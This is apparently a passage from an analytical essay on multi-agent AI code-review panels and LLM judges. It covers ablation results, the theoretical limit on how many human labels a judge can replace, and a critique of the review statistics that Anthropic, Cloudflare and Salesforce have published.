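A panel may beat the single reviewer because of only one of its parts, while the others just add cost. To find out, the team reruns the panel on the same code, leaving out one part at a time, such as the skeptics or one of the reviewers.

Creed's prompt has a model list what the code does, infer what the programmer assumed, ask whether each assumption is reasonable, and work out when it fails. Removing the first step cut the number of known flaws found from 39 to 30, and removing either of the last two cut it to 33. Liu and Böhme conclude that all three of these steps are necessary, which is too strong for the last two. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop of six if removing a step lost six flaws and gained none, but quite a plausible one if it lost eight and gained two. The totals don't show which happened.

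Another experiment shows why a team should test its skeptics before relying on them. When Creed replaced VulTrial's first agent, the three debating agents cut Creed's 310 findings to about 50, but they also cut the number of known flaws on the list from 39 to 18. A team that measured only the length of the list would have missed that loss.

Removing one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. If the skeptics and the final coordinator discard the same false findings, removing only one will change little, and the team may conclude that neither is useful. The team should also try removing both.

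### How many labels can a judge save?

If two engineers each spend half an hour on every change, labelling 400 changes takes 400 hours. The correction described earlier, in which a model judges thousands of changes and engineers check only a random sample, can save some of this work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much.

The saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Suppose a team would need *n* labels to estimate a coding model's pass rate without a judge. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best possible correction still needs

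(1 − *ρ*²) × *n* labels

to be equally precise. Dorner and colleagues proved that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates. The engineers then still have to do at least half of the labelling, however many verdicts the judge provides.

If a coding model writes sound code 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 30% of faulty code and rejects 10% of sound code, the judge is right 88% of the time and the limit applies. In this case *ρ*² is about 0.24, so the judge replaces only about 240 of 1,000 labels. The proof doesn't depend on how the judge reaches its verdicts, so it also covers a panel's majority vote.

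The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than writing the code. A judge that accepted 5% of the same model's faulty code and rejected 2% of its sound code would be right 97.7% of the time and could replace 78% of the labels. On very hard tasks, even a mediocre judge may be right more often than the coding model. But in experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that judges could replace more than half of the labels only when strong models judged much weaker ones. The theorem also assumes that the engineers' sample is random, and it applies to a model's average score, not to the verdict on any one change.

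A judge that agrees closely with experts may still replace few of their labels. In the example, a judge that approved everything would agree with the engineers 90% of the time but replace none of their labels. A judge with high agreement may also rank models incorrectly. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than twice its error rate, which is eight percentage points for a judge with 96% agreement.

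In the worst case, the judge reverses the ranking. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. Models X and Y both get those 80 right, but X gets 5 of the other 20 right and Y gets 15. The judge counts each of these extra correct answers as a mistake, so X scores 95% and Y scores 85%, when their true scores are 85% and 95%. A code reviewer that has misunderstood the task could give good programmers lower scores in the same way.

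*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the calculation, like the regression on students' programs described earlier, and can let those rates vary by type of item.

### What companies report about their own panels

Anthropic and Cloudflare have published figures from daily use. Anthropic launched its tool, Code Review, in March 2026. The table combines Anthropic's own figures with those in Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests* and ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*.

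| | Anthropic | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per review | $15–25 on average | $1.19 on average |
| Duration | About 20 minutes on average | 3 minutes 39 seconds (median) |
| Findings per review | 0.5 on changes under 50 lines, 7.5 on those over 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Sign of false alarms | Engineers mark under 1% of findings as incorrect | Engineers override the panel on 0.6% of merge requests |
| Rate of missed defects | Not given | Not given |

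The prices aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic's is what a customer pays and Cloudflare's is an internal cost that counts one of its models as free. Cloudflare reviews each merge request 2.7 times on average, as engineers push new versions, so the cost per merge request is about $3.25. It saves money by using smaller panels for smaller changes. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets one general reviewer and a coordinator, at an average of $0.20, while a full panel costs $1.68.

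Anthropic reports that the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. According to ITPro, the comparison is with human reviewers. A panel that invented problems could produce the same rise.

The low share of findings marked incorrect is better evidence, but engineers may leave false findings unmarked. Suppose 200 of 1,000 findings are false and busy engineers mark only one false finding in 25. They would mark 8, or 0.8% of all findings. The company could then truthfully report a figure under 1% while a fifth of the findings were wrong. I doubt that Anthropic's findings are that bad, since engineers would probably complain, but the published figure can't rule it out. It would help to know how many findings led engineers to change the code, although people sometimes change working code just to satisfy a reviewer.

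Neither figure can include missed defects, because nobody comments on or marks them. The recall figures in the OpenCodeReview study were for a different Anthropic tool, Claude Code's built-in review command, so they are weak evidence about this panel.

Cloudflare's 0.6% override rate is hard to interpret because it is a share of all merge requests. Engineers mainly need an override when the panel blocks a merge request, and Cloudflare doesn't report how often that happens. If the panel blocked 2,000 of the 48,095 merge requests, for example, the 288 overrides would equal 14% of the blocks. Engineers may also override the panel to ship an urgent fix or because a model provider failed, so an override doesn't necessarily mean the panel raised a false alarm.

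Cloudflare's counts for each specialist are also hard to interpret. It says the security reviewer has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own table the code quality reviewer's proportion is 8.6%. The reviewers rate severity themselves, and a count doesn't show whether another reviewer would have found the same defect. Cloudflare could learn more about this by removing a specialist for a sample of changes. It does acknowledge that its panel struggles with the reasons behind a system's design, effects on other programs, and bugs that depend on exact timing.

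Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a panel at Salesforce with independent critics, an advocate and a judge. The judge can change a pass to a failure but not a failure to a pass, so it can't correct an earlier step that wrongly failed sound code. The evidence comes from two pieces of work. In the one described in detail, the panel required no changes, but a panel that approved everything would have given the same result.

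All three companies could estimate how many defects their panels missed by having engineers carefully check a random sample of the changes the panels passed. If the engineers found no serious defect in 300 such changes, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the changes its panel passed contained one its engineers would recognise.
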